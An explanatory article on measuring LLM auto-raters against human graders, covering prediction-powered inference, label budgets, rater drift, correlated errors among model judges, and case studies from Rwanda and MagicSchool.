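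In Arawjo's simulations, auto-raters began to save a useful number of human labels at a ρ² of about 0.4, where the labels were equivalent to roughly 1.5 times as many without an auto-rater. At 0.6, they were equivalent to 2.3 times as many. Below 0.2, the auto-rater was barely worth using. For pass-or-fail grading, a ρ² of 0.4 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and a ρ² of 0.2 to about 0.43, so several of the MT-Bench judges compared earlier would fall close to the lower threshold. A small pool of outputs also limits the gain. With 30 human labels and 300 auto-graded outputs, a ρ² of 0.4 adds the equivalent of only 17 labels.

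A team that uses an auto-rater's scores needs to correct them, even if the auto-rater saves few labels. Arawjo shows this with 860 real student essays on four topics. Six language models scored the essays, and the average of their scores agreed with trained human raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66, which researchers usually call substantial. A statistical test on the raw model scores found a highly significant difference between topics (*p* = 0.0002), but the human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.47). The models had overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another.

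With 30 human-scored essays per topic, a test corrected with prediction-powered inference (PPI) found no significant difference. When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random selections of essays to label, the corrected method produced a false finding 3.7% of the time, the same rate as using the human labels alone. The uneven bias could be detected from the human labels but not from the overall agreement figure.

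### What live traffic does to the assumptions

PPI assumes that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs the team wants to describe. If the supervisors label only replies that customers complained about, the average difference reflects the auto-rater's mistakes on those replies. Using it to correct the score for all replies can make the estimate less accurate than leaving it uncorrected.

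A random sample can also be out of date. Suppose the seller found that the human pass rate was 4 points higher than the auto-rater's when 80% of replies were good. The agent then gets worse and only 70% are good, while the auto-rater keeps its original sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.80. The raw pass rate falls to 69%. PPI with the old labels adds 4 points and gives 73%, while the error-rate correction gives the true share of 70%.

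Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction because it stays accurate when the share of good outputs changes, as long as the auto-rater's error rates on good and bad outputs stay the same. It also works when a team deliberately fills the labelled set with failures, provided those failures resemble ordinary ones. In their simulation, it was the only one of five methods that remained unbiased when the true pass rate was 50% in the test data and anywhere from 25% to 75% in the labelled data.

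But live traffic often changes the auto-rater's error rates too. The kettle sale changed them by changing the kinds of mistake the agent made. Training the agent on the auto-rater's scores also changes them, because it leaves the mistakes the auto-rater misses. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length or style could have the same effect. They suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, though each group then needs enough labels.

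A team that has human labels from the same period as the scores doesn't have to assume that anything stayed constant. It can label a sample in which every reply from the week had an equal chance of selection, then use those labels to correct that week's average. If it deliberately samples some groups more heavily, as Netflix does, it has to weight the labels to compensate.

Combining several weeks of labels gives a narrower interval but makes the corrected score slower to reflect changes. Suppose the seller combines four equal weekly samples, and in the fourth week the agent gets worse and the auto-rater more lenient. The average difference is +4 points in each of the first three weeks and about −6 in the last, or +1.5 overall. The corrected pass rate for the last week would be about 78%, when the true figure is 70%. A team that combines weeks should therefore look at each week's differences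 separately first.

PPI also needs labels that nobody has used to tune the auto-rater. Otherwise the differences between the auto-rater's scores and the human labels will be smaller on the labelled replies than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo warns that even informally reading the disagreements and then changing the prompt has this effect.

### How many labels to collect

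A team can work out its label budget from the margin of error it wants. For human labels alone, the number is

1.96² × θ(1 − θ) / margin²

For a pass rate near 70% and a margin of three points, this is 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0009, or about 900 labels. PPI++ requires roughly 1 − ρ² times as many, and slightly more when the pool of auto-graded outputs is small. The table gives approximate label counts for the seller, assuming 10,000 auto-graded replies and labels drawn at random.

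| 95% margin of error | Human labels alone | Error-rate correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 320 | 410 | 180 |
| 3 points | 900 | 1,320 | 510 |
| 2 points | 2,020 | 4,260 | 1,200 |

Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many human labels. Comparing two months also takes more labels than measuring one, because both estimates are uncertain. If each month has a margin of three points, the difference between them has a margin of 4.2 points, so a real fall of three points could easily go undetected. A team that wants a reliable figure for Spanish replies needs a separate sample of them, about as large as the sample for all customers.

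For small budgets, Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system or condition, and his software does not report corrected statistics below 15. These are minimums for the method to work properly, but with 30 labels and the seller's auto-rater, the margin would still be about 12 points.

Teams can also reduce the number of labels they need by changing how they draw the sample. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence, then sampled at random within each group. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.5 points when they sampled in proportion to each group's size. By the usual formula, a simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points and would have needed roughly a quarter more labels to match the grouped sample. But taking the same number of answers from every group raised the error to 4.6 points, because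 too many of the labels went to small groups. The model's confidence was often too high, but this didn't bias the estimate because the method used confidence only to group the answers.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a pass-or-fail test of whether a system meets a required standard. The test estimates the auto-rater's error rates from a small set of human labels. It then sets the passing score to allow for uncertainty in those estimates, so that the chance of approving a system that falls short stays below a chosen limit. A system well above the standard could pass with few labels, while one close to it might need thousands.

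Grading time depends on the task. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) report in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* that grading 10 to 15 voice conversations took a six-hour day, or 24 to 36 minutes each, because the grader had to trace every speech-recognition error. At that pace, one person would need 34 to 51 working days to produce the 510 labels for a three-point margin, compared with 60 to 90 days for the 900 labels needed without an auto-rater. If the seller's supervisors can grade a short kettle reply in three minutes, 510 labels would take about 25 hours, or three times that if three people grade every reply.

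## How far the human panel can be trusted

PPI and the error-rate correction both treat the supervisors' verdicts as the truth. If the supervisors are wrong, the corrected pass rate is wrong as well, and the confidence interval around it doesn't show this.

### Raters who agree on a mistake

Suppose the refund policy allows ten working days, and 60 of 1,000 replies promise the money "within two weeks". Those replies are correct, but all three supervisors misread the policy as ten calendar days and mark them wrong. Because the supervisors agree with one another, no measure of agreement within the panel reveals the mistake.

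An auto-rater that counted the days correctly would lose six points of raw agreement with the panel, and PPI would put the corrected pass rate six points too low. Tuning the auto-rater to these labels would make it repeat the same misreading.

Measurement specialists call consistency "reliability" and measuring the right thing "validity". Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer, applies the distinction to AI evaluation in an opinion piece for the Hindustan Times. In one of Tallam's examples, a public-service chatbot correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. Raters whose rubric covers only factual accuracy could all pass that answer, and adding more raters with the same rubric wouldn't correct for the omission.

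The seller needs evidence from outside the panel to find a misreading that its members share. Someone who hasn't attended the panel's training could grade 30 replies directly from the policy, or the seller could check when refunds arrived. Meetings like the one the Salesforce contractors held before rating make raters more consistent, but they can also spread one person's misreading to everybody.

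### Random mistakes in human labels

Mistakes that raters don't share can also badly distort an auto-rater's measured accuracy. Suppose 900 of 1,000 replies are good, and one supervisor mislabels a random 5% of the good replies and a random 5% of the bad ones. The supervisor wrongly fails 45 good replies and rightly fails 95 bad ones, 140 in all. A perfect auto-rater would fail only 95 of those 140, so its measured specificity would be 68%.

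If three supervisors grade every reply and make their mistakes independently, the majority is wrong on 0.7% of replies, and the perfect auto-rater's measured specificity rises to 94%. This takes 3,000 verdicts. The seller could do about as well with 1,280 if one supervisor graded every reply and two others regraded the 140 that the first one failed, though about five bad replies that the first supervisor passed would stay mislabelled.

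### More replies or more raters

With a fixed number of labels, more raters per reply means fewer replies. For an average such as the pass rate, the variance of the estimate is

B / N + W / (N × K)

where N is the number of replies, K is the number of raters per reply, B measures how much replies differ from one another, and W measures how much raters differ on the same reply. The total N × K is fixed, so the second term is the same however the seller divides the labels, while the first shrinks as the number of replies grows. If B is 0.12 and W is 0.09, 300 labels give a margin of error of 5.2 points with one rater on each of 300 replies, 7.6 points with three raters on 100 replies, and 9.4 points with five raters on 60.

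*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, examines how to divide the labels to tell a better model from a worse one. The models in the study label items, as human raters do, so the results apply most directly to a team choosing between two auto-raters.

The researchers used a simulation. For each item, it draws probabilities, such as an 80% chance that a rater calls a comment toxic, from a distribution fitted to real data. It then uses those probabilities to draw K human labels and K answers from model A, so A imitates people perfectly. Model B uses the same probabilities with some random noise added. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times and compared the gap between the models with the gap that would appear if both were equally good. They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels, with 1 to 500 raters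 per item.

The table shows the smallest budget that reliably separated the models when the noise had a weight of 30%, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget. "Majority" compares each model's most common answer with the most common human label. "Spread" compares the shares of all the answers.

| Dataset | Majority: labels | Majority: raters per item | Spread: labels | Spread: raters per item |
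|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive text, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, job changes | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

The two measures need different designs. Suppose 80% of people call a comment toxic, and model A labels it toxic 80% of the time, while the noise lowers model B's share to 71%. With one answer from each model, A matches the usual human verdict more often. With 100 answers from each, the majority answer is "toxic" for both models almost every time, so the difference disappears. The shares still differ, but measuring them takes many answers. The standard error of a share near 80% is 18 points with five raters and 4 points with 100.

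Korn and Welty (2026) summarise the study for Google in *Building better AI benchmarks* and conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. The table supports this for the spread of opinion, but one or two raters worked best for majority verdicts on four of the five datasets. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found that system rankings were more stable with one rating on each of *n* documents than with two ratings on each of *n*/2 documents.

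The best designs for measuring spread also used very few items, with six to eight on four of the datasets and one on the fifth. This can work in the simulation because model B gets the same weight of noise on every item. A real auto-rater might be worse only on replies about refurbished kettles, and a sample of eight could easily include none of those. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't explore other kinds of noise or test their recommendations on newly collected labels.

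The simulation also treats every label as independent, although the same person usually grades many items. In a follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) resampled real labels in a way that preserved each rater's habits. In the toxicity data, where the same raters had labelled batches of 20 comments, accounting for this raised the number of labels needed to compare majority verdicts from 500 to 2,500.

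The seller's panel has the same weakness. If supervisors' individual pass rates typically differ from the average by six points, the average of three supervisors has a standard error of about 3.5 points, however many replies they grade. This error matters if the three stand in for a larger group, such as all support staff or all customers, but not if the company has decided that these three people set the standard.

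### Criteria that change during grading

Collecting more labels doesn't settle how to handle criteria drift. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues introduced the term in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), after watching nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks. A language model suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and writes several candidate checks for each. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen selects the checks that best match those marks. The outputs in the study were named entities, such as companies, extracted from 100 tweets.

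Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants first failed any output that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most entities were proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they considered acceptable, in order to match their earlier grades. This made the labels more consistent but less valid, because they didn't record the participant's change of mind.

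The sessions lasted 45 to 75 minutes, so the participants may have needed more time to settle on their criteria. Shankar and colleagues doubt this because the participants adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw, and new outputs would keep arriving. The study was too short to test that argument. Supervisors who have handled refunds for years probably start with firmer criteria, but a new support agent could still produce replies unlike any they have judged.

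A changed label can therefore be an error or the result of a better standard, and the pattern of changes helps show which. Suppose the supervisors regrade 200 October replies in March without seeing their old labels, and 20 verdicts change. If ten go from pass to fail and ten from fail to pass, with no common theme, the likely causes are carelessness and close calls. If nearly all go from pass to fail and involve a second cracked kettle, the supervisors are applying their new rule. If nearly all go from pass to fail but have no common theme, the supervisors have probably become harsher without deciding to.

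Even a deliberate change can make the standard worse. Accepting outputs in which most entities are proper nouns may correct an unreasonable rule or may mean that people have got used to a faulty system. Which is true depends on what the output is for. If another program needs every entity to be a proper noun, the original rule was right. The seller should write down the reason for each change, have whoever is responsible for the policy approve it, and regrade a sample of old replies under the new rule. It should also keep the original labels so that people can later measure the effect of the change.

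### Raters who become harsher or more lenient

Testing organisations have long studied gradual changes in raters, because an exam score should mean the same thing whenever somebody marks the paper. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* tested for such changes in exams where examiners watch students perform clinical tasks. The researchers inserted filmed performances among the live ones. Examiners scored the same films 1.3 points (6.2%) lower late in the sequence than early in it. The ordinary exam scores showed no significant trend, so only the repeated films revealed the change.

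Raters don't always become harsher. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, found that essay raters drifted towards the mean over five periods, so a panel's average can stay steady while its individual members change. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) examined a national English exam from 2002 to 2014 and found that individual raters' severity and consistency were not stable, which made it difficult to predict from one exam to the next.

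The effect of rater drift on final scores can be tiny. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, a research summary by the scoring company Measurement Inc., reports that essay raters became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The net effect was less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. But a student's score combines many items, so opposite errors can cancel out, which can't happen with a single pass-or-fail verdict on a kettle reply.

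The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests American school students, has a second person rescore 5% of answers in large state samples and 25% in smaller national ones. Current scorers also rescore answers from an earlier assessment to check consistency over the years. According to NAEP's 2008 page *Scoring Monitoring*, supervisors reread scored answers, and trainers use calibration sets to keep the team to the standard. They also work with individuals who score inaccurately.

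NAEP also expects less agreement between scorers on more complex tasks. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which publishes NAEP's documentation, expects nearly 100% exact agreement on a simple two-point mathematics question but accepts 60% on a complex writing task with a six-point scale. When scorers rescore answers from an earlier year, they should match the old scores about as often as that year's scorers matched each other.

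The seller could adopt these methods by mixing 20 old replies into each weekly batch without marking them. The replies should be several months old, so that the supervisors don't remember their earlier verdicts, and shouldn't contain dates or discontinued products that reveal their age. If one supervisor has drifted, retraining that person may be enough. If all three have shifted in the same direction, somebody should check whether they had a good reason before retraining them.

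How the seller picks the old replies also matters. Suppose it takes 100 replies that the supervisor with the 5% error rate passed in October and 100 that the same supervisor failed. Even if the supervisor hasn't changed, regrading will produce about 128 passes instead of 100, because nearly a third of the "failed" replies were good ones that the supervisor had mislabelled, and most of these now pass. The supervisor would seem to have become more lenient. Drawing the old replies at random avoids this. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, similarly warn that the usual statistics for rescored papers assume the wrong sampling model.

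### Labels given after seeing a model's answer

Human raters' judgments can also shift towards the auto-rater's. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 crowd workers to label quotes from community conversations by theme. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 quotes about health and vaccination in New York. Some worked without help, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as text or already highlighted on the screen.

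Without suggestions, the majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% on average. With suggestions, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent the effect. The assisted workers were no faster but felt more confident.

The researchers then graded GPT-4 against both sets of human labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the right labels and adds fewer wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels people made after seeing GPT-4's text suggestions, although GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases. The suggestions could also have changed the conclusions of a study based on these labels. The theme "basing decisions on data" appeared 4 times in the unassisted labels and 19 times in the assisted ones.

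Some of the suggestions may have improved the labels. Unassisted workers agreed with one another only at low to medium levels, and the experiment had no independent record of the correct themes. Experts might also resist suggestions better than crowd workers do. But even good suggestions make the labels unsuitable for checking the model that made the suggestions, because agreement between the labels and the model then partly reflects its influence on the labelers.

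The seller's first worked example shows how large the distortion could be. The auto-rater agreed with the supervisors on 91% of replies and had a specificity of 30%. If the supervisors had seen its verdicts first and adopted them in half of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, agreement would have risen to 95.5% and specificity to 53% without any change to the auto-rater.

Panel members should record a label before they see the auto-rater's verdict. They can look at the verdict afterwards, since it may help them notice something they missed, but the seller should store any second label separately. If supervisors reconsider only the replies where they and the auto-rater disagree, every label they change will raise agreement, and mistakes they share with the auto-rater will stay hidden, so they should also reconsider a random sample of the replies where both agreed.

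### Who sits on the panel

Tallam points out that a government official knows whether a chatbot has quoted a rule accurately, while a citizen knows whether the instructions can be followed. The seller's supervisors can judge whether a reply fits the refund policy, but customers can better judge whether it makes sense to them. Crowd workers are useful when a team needs many opinions on ordinary language, though they may know neither the policy nor the customers. A team can give each group the criteria it is qualified to judge and report the results separately.

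Combining the groups in one vote can hide a problem that affects a minority. Suppose 50 replies tell customers to print a return label, and one of five panel members has no printer. That person fails all 50 replies, but the other four pass them, so the majority vote labels every reply as good. An auto-rater that passes them all then agrees perfectly with the panel. A panel that mirrors the customers doesn't fix this, because if one customer in five has no printer, the one panel member in five without a printer will still be outvoted.

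A careless rater might also lose 50 votes, so the count alone doesn't show whether a rater is careless or has found a real problem. The careless rater's lost votes would probably be scattered across topics, while the other's would all concern printing. To see the difference, the seller has to keep each label with a code for the rater who gave it. Pandita and colleagues note in their follow-up that evaluation datasets often lack such codes.

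Some disagreements between raters require a decision from the company. Tallam argues that if raters split over whether the agent should offer an immediate refund or suggest troubleshooting first, that is a question of business policy, and the company shouldn't leave it to a vote among hired labellers.

### What to hold fixed when both sides change

Suppose the seller retrains its supervisors and edits the auto-rater's prompt in the same month, and agreement between them rises from 85% to 92%. The auto-rater may have improved, or the supervisors may have moved closer to it. To find out, the seller needs verdicts on the same set of replies from the supervisors before and after retraining, and from the auto-rater with the old and new prompts. The table gives invented agreement rates for 200 replies.

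| | Old auto-rater | New auto-rater |
|---|---|---|
| Labels before retraining | 85% | 84% |
| Labels after retraining | 91% | 92% |

Changing the auto-rater moved agreement by only one point in either direction, so nearly all of the rise came from the supervisors. Their new labels may be better, but the seller can't credit the new prompt with the rise. The seller also needs to check that the retraining didn't use the auto-rater's verdicts as examples, because that would raise agreement even if those verdicts were wrong.

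The grading procedure has to stay the same too. NCES reports that NAEP's agreement figures for writing differed significantly between 2002 and 2007, mainly because its scoring procedures had changed. In 2002, two or more raters often discussed difficult answers, while in 2007 every rater scored alone. Throughout a comparison, the seller should therefore keep the same number of raters per reply, the same rule for combining their verdicts and the same ban on discussion.

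NAEP also rarely changes its scoring guides after their first full use, according to NCES. A seller can't freeze its refund rules for years, but it can measure the effect of each change. When the rule about second cracked kettles takes effect, one group of supervisors could grade 100 random replies under the old rubric, and a second group could grade the same replies under the new one. The groups could then swap rubrics and grade another 100, so that a harsher group doesn't distort the result. If 78% of the replies pass under the old rubric and 70% under the new one, the seller can expect its human pass rate to fall by roughly eight points even if the support agent hasn't changed.

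## The case for keeping a human panel, and the objections

All this grading takes the supervisors away from customers, so the seller needs a good reason to keep it going. The argument for a standing panel has four premises:

1. Nobody can tell how accurate an auto-rater is from its scores alone.
2. Its accuracy can change after a team starts using it.
3. The automatic checks a team could use instead are not independent enough to replace people.
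4. The errors a panel prevents cost more than the panel.

Without the premise about cost, the argument shows only that a team sometimes needs human labels, and an occasional audit could supply those.

### Hidden accuracy and later changes

An auto-rater's scores alone can't establish its accuracy, because under the pass-rate equation many combinations of true quality and error rates give the same pass rate. The only exception is when something other than a grader can settle the answer. For example, if a program can confirm that a refund went through, the seller can measure the auto-rater's accuracy on that point without asking a supervisor.

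The evidence that an auto-rater's accuracy can change is also strong. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe a case at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. A vendor upgraded the model behind one auto-rater, and the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team had to investigate before it could tell that the drop came from a change in the measurement rather than in the product.

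Anybody would notice a drop that large, but a five-point change would be much easier to miss. It is also unclear how often such changes happen, because Netflix saw no drift in five weeks and a handful of incidents elsewhere doesn't give a rate. The premise is true as stated, but it doesn't establish how often a team should check.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Another model can replace a person as a check only if it catches what the auto-rater misses. Suppose the auto-rater catches 90 of 100 bad replies. A person who catches 70% of bad replies of every kind will find 7 of the 10 it missed. A second model might also catch 90 of the 100, but find only 3 of those 10 because it tends to miss the same kinds of replies. The person is then the more useful check, despite catching fewer bad replies overall.

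In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

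The team also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because they got credit for wrong answers that matched the key, and understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they got no credit for correct answers where the key was wrong.

Statisticians describe the effect of shared errors as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

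Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine independent votes if their errors are uncorrelated, and as one vote if their errors are identical.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. In the main experiment, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. The label chosen by the majority of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

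The majority verdict of the nine model judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the majority by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. All nine agreed on 319 of the pairs, and 9% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagree on. But even on pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes.

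Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. The three judges were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority verdict was right 93.3% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

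Running one model several times helps even less. Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated runs of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. With the smallest Qwen3 model, using five votes instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Human raters share errors too, though perhaps fewer than auto-raters do. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. That estimate is probably too high for a small company panel, because it is based on labels drawn at random from a large pool of annotators and so leaves out the mistakes that three supervisors might share because they trained together.

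### The best case for a jury of models

A jury is a group of models that grade the same output and combine their verdicts. The best argument for relying on a jury is that a team without human labels doesn't know which judge is best. In Kohli's main experiment, picking one of the nine judges at random would give the right verdict 67.5% of the time on average, 4.5 points less than the jury. Kohli points out that earlier work in favour of juries had compared them with the average judge.

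A diverse jury can also balance strict and lenient judges. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as judges, and Gemini seemed the strictest. In its leave-one-out tests, agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.58 to 0.77, and the paper concludes that none of the three judges is redundant. A jury can also help with monitoring, because an update by one provider changes only that provider's judge.

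Mixing strong and weak models makes a jury's votes more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier models, the number of effective votes on RewardBench rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed jury's majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time on that benchmark, slightly below the three-model jury's 93.3%. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the mixed jury did best of all the juries at 71.3%, ten pairs ahead of the three-model jury's 68.0%.

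*Who Judges the Judge?* reports the most favourable result. Its method, which picks a different jury for each item, beat both the best single judge and fixed juries on every task tested. But a team using it has to predict which judges will be reliable on which items, and human labels are the obvious data to learn this from.

Other juries have done no better than their best member. In *AgentJudgeBench*, a jury of six only matched the top judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found no clear gain in any of seven comparisons from taking the median score of several judges.

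Agreement within a jury can also look like stronger evidence than it is. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four judges ranked models on legal tasks almost identically, which the paper takes as a sign of genuine differences in quality. That may be right, but judges with a shared bias could produce the same ranking. Treating every vote as a separate observation makes this problem worse. In simulated comparisons of 100 pairs, Hossain and colleagues found that 79% of results were statistically significant when they counted every vote separately, compared with 52% when they counted each pair once.

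A diverse jury is good enough to spot a change in one judge or screen out obviously bad outputs. But a team can't establish the jury's accuracy without trusted labels, because it needs them to find out how many errors the judges share.

### Clinicians and models in Rwanda

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) shows what a shared error can look like. Community health workers in Rwanda had written questions like those they might ask a doctor, and local clinicians and five language models had answered them. The researchers randomly sampled 524 query-response pairs, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda.

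Six general practitioners from a district hospital graded the responses in two panels of three. Two members of each panel independently scored every response from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. They then discussed any scores more than a point apart, guided by the third member. The researchers dropped 18 pairs on which the graders couldn't resolve their differences. This left 506 pairs, the number given in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, the original study that collected the ratings.

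Five other models graded the same responses, using the full rubric and four examples of human scores. A model counted as matching the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

| Judge or jury | Criteria matched, of 11 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 |
| MedGemma | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 |
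| Jury with equal weights | 1 |
| Best jury with fitted weights | 5 |

(The paper's discussion gives 1 for GPT-5.) The jury with equal weights did worse than Claude alone, even though Gemini was usually too lenient and GPT-5 too harsh, which is when a jury should help most. The researchers fitted the best jury's weights to the clinicians' own scores, so its result is optimistic, and nobody could have built it without the human panel.

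No judge or jury matched the clinicians on potential for demographic bias. Almost all the models gave every response a perfect score, while the clinicians thought some responses were biased. No choice of weights could fix this, because the models had no useful differences to combine. Across all criteria, the models agreed with one another more (average kappa 0.53) than the clinicians did (0.32), so a team that looked only at consistency would have preferred the models. But agreement between models and clinicians was only 0.22.

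The study tested a simple prompt, and Williams and colleagues think local medical guidelines or better examples might narrow the gap. They contrast their results with HealthBench's, where GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria. HealthBench used yes-or-no criteria written for each case, which are easier to apply than a general question about bias. But someone who recognises the bias would first have to write those criteria. The clinicians' consensus is also an imperfect standard, and the models may have been closer to the truth on some of the other criteria.

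An auto-rater can agree closely with experts even on a sensitive medical subject. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, GPT-4o graded how chatbots handled conversations about suicide risk. Its agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81 after correcting for chance, and it agreed with individual clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

In Rwanda, human grading cost $9.17 per response, roughly 75 times as much as the most expensive model, which cost about $0.12. At those prices, grading 10,000 responses would cost about $92,000 with clinicians and $1,200 with the model. But a panel only has to grade a sample. Adding 300 human labels to the model's grades would cost another $2,750, which is more than the auto-rating itself costs but far less than having people grade everything.

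### What MagicSchool's synthetic tests can certify

MagicSchool's auto-raters had the opposite problem. They flagged too many failures, so analysts were spending their time on good outputs. Over six months, the auto-raters reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model did not confirm 94% of those failures.

The company reworked 21 auto-raters, each looking for one kind of failure, such as excessive praise or a mishandled safety concern. It rewrote the rubrics so that outputs fail only for clear and serious problems, and chose a suitable model for each auto-rater. For most of them, it also ran the model three to five times on each output and flagged the output only if it failed every time.

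The team tested the changes on two synthetic sets, one of 2,482 difficult but mostly acceptable cases and one of 570 severe failures.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms on the 2,482 difficult cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Alarms judged correct | 24 | 43 |
| Share of alarms judged correct | 0.6% | 49% |
| Severe failures caught by the weakest auto-rater | 73% | 100% |

This is a large improvement, even though the two audits differed. People checked all 88 later alarms, but the team used fixed rules to dismiss some of the earlier ones. The paper is inconsistent about 20 of the later alarms, which are false according to its text but real according to a table caption. If the caption is right, the share of correct alarms rises to 72%.

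The perfect score on severe failures is less impressive because of how the team chose the cases. People confirmed that each case was a clear failure, but for most categories several language models also had to agree. The team dropped cases on which people and models disagreed, which removed the kind of failure that models tend to miss. The auto-rater for discriminatory content caught all of its severe cases, but those were deliberately blatant, so the result doesn't show that it would notice the subtler bias that the clinicians saw in Rwanda.

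Some of the sets were also small. An auto-rater that catches 12 out of 12 failures could have a true catch rate as low as 73.5%. A severe-failure set is worth rerunning after every change of model or prompt, since any new miss is a clear warning, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary failures the auto-rater misses.

The set of difficult cases can't show this either, because nobody labelled the cases that raised no alarm. The old auto-raters had missed some real failures despite raising 4,002 alarms, and the new ones may miss others. Requiring every run to agree makes missed failures more likely. If one run catches a borderline failure 80% of the time, five independent runs will all catch it only 33% of the time. Real runs are far from independent, so the loss is probably smaller. MagicSchool also records split verdicts in a lower-priority list. Rohlfs and colleagues say the unanimity rule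 would be wrong for live moderation.

The team used the difficult cases to choose the new settings, so its results on those cases may not carry over to new ones. RAND found a related problem when it used software to improve grading prompts. The revised prompts often fit synthetic validation data too closely.

Rohlfs and O'Keefe (2026), in *How we evaluate and improve grade-level alignment in MagicSchool*, respond to an independent finding that MagicSchool's content met grade-level expectations only about two-thirds of the time. After the rework, the company's auto-rater for language above a student's level flagged none of the 2,482 cases. The two checks used different content and standards, so they don't directly contradict each other. But an auto-rater that fails only extreme cases can't show whether ordinary content is at the right level.

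MagicSchool stopped using random samples of real output in its test pool because true failures were too rare. A human panel reading random outputs would also see very few severe failures, which is a fair objection to relying on one. But MagicSchool still needed people to confirm the severe cases, review the alarms and investigate the sudden fall in the pass rate. The company also built its list of risks from problems seen in real use.

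### When models grade better than the available people

Some auto-raters already grade as well as the people a company could hire. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found that 27 of 54 models agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. RAND's best auto-rater sometimes beat non-expert graders.

To show that a model is better than those raters, however, a team needs a better standard than their verdicts, such as an answer key, verdicts from a few stronger experts or evidence of what happened afterwards. The objection is therefore a good reason to stop paying for weak raters, but whether the team still needs people depends on the task.

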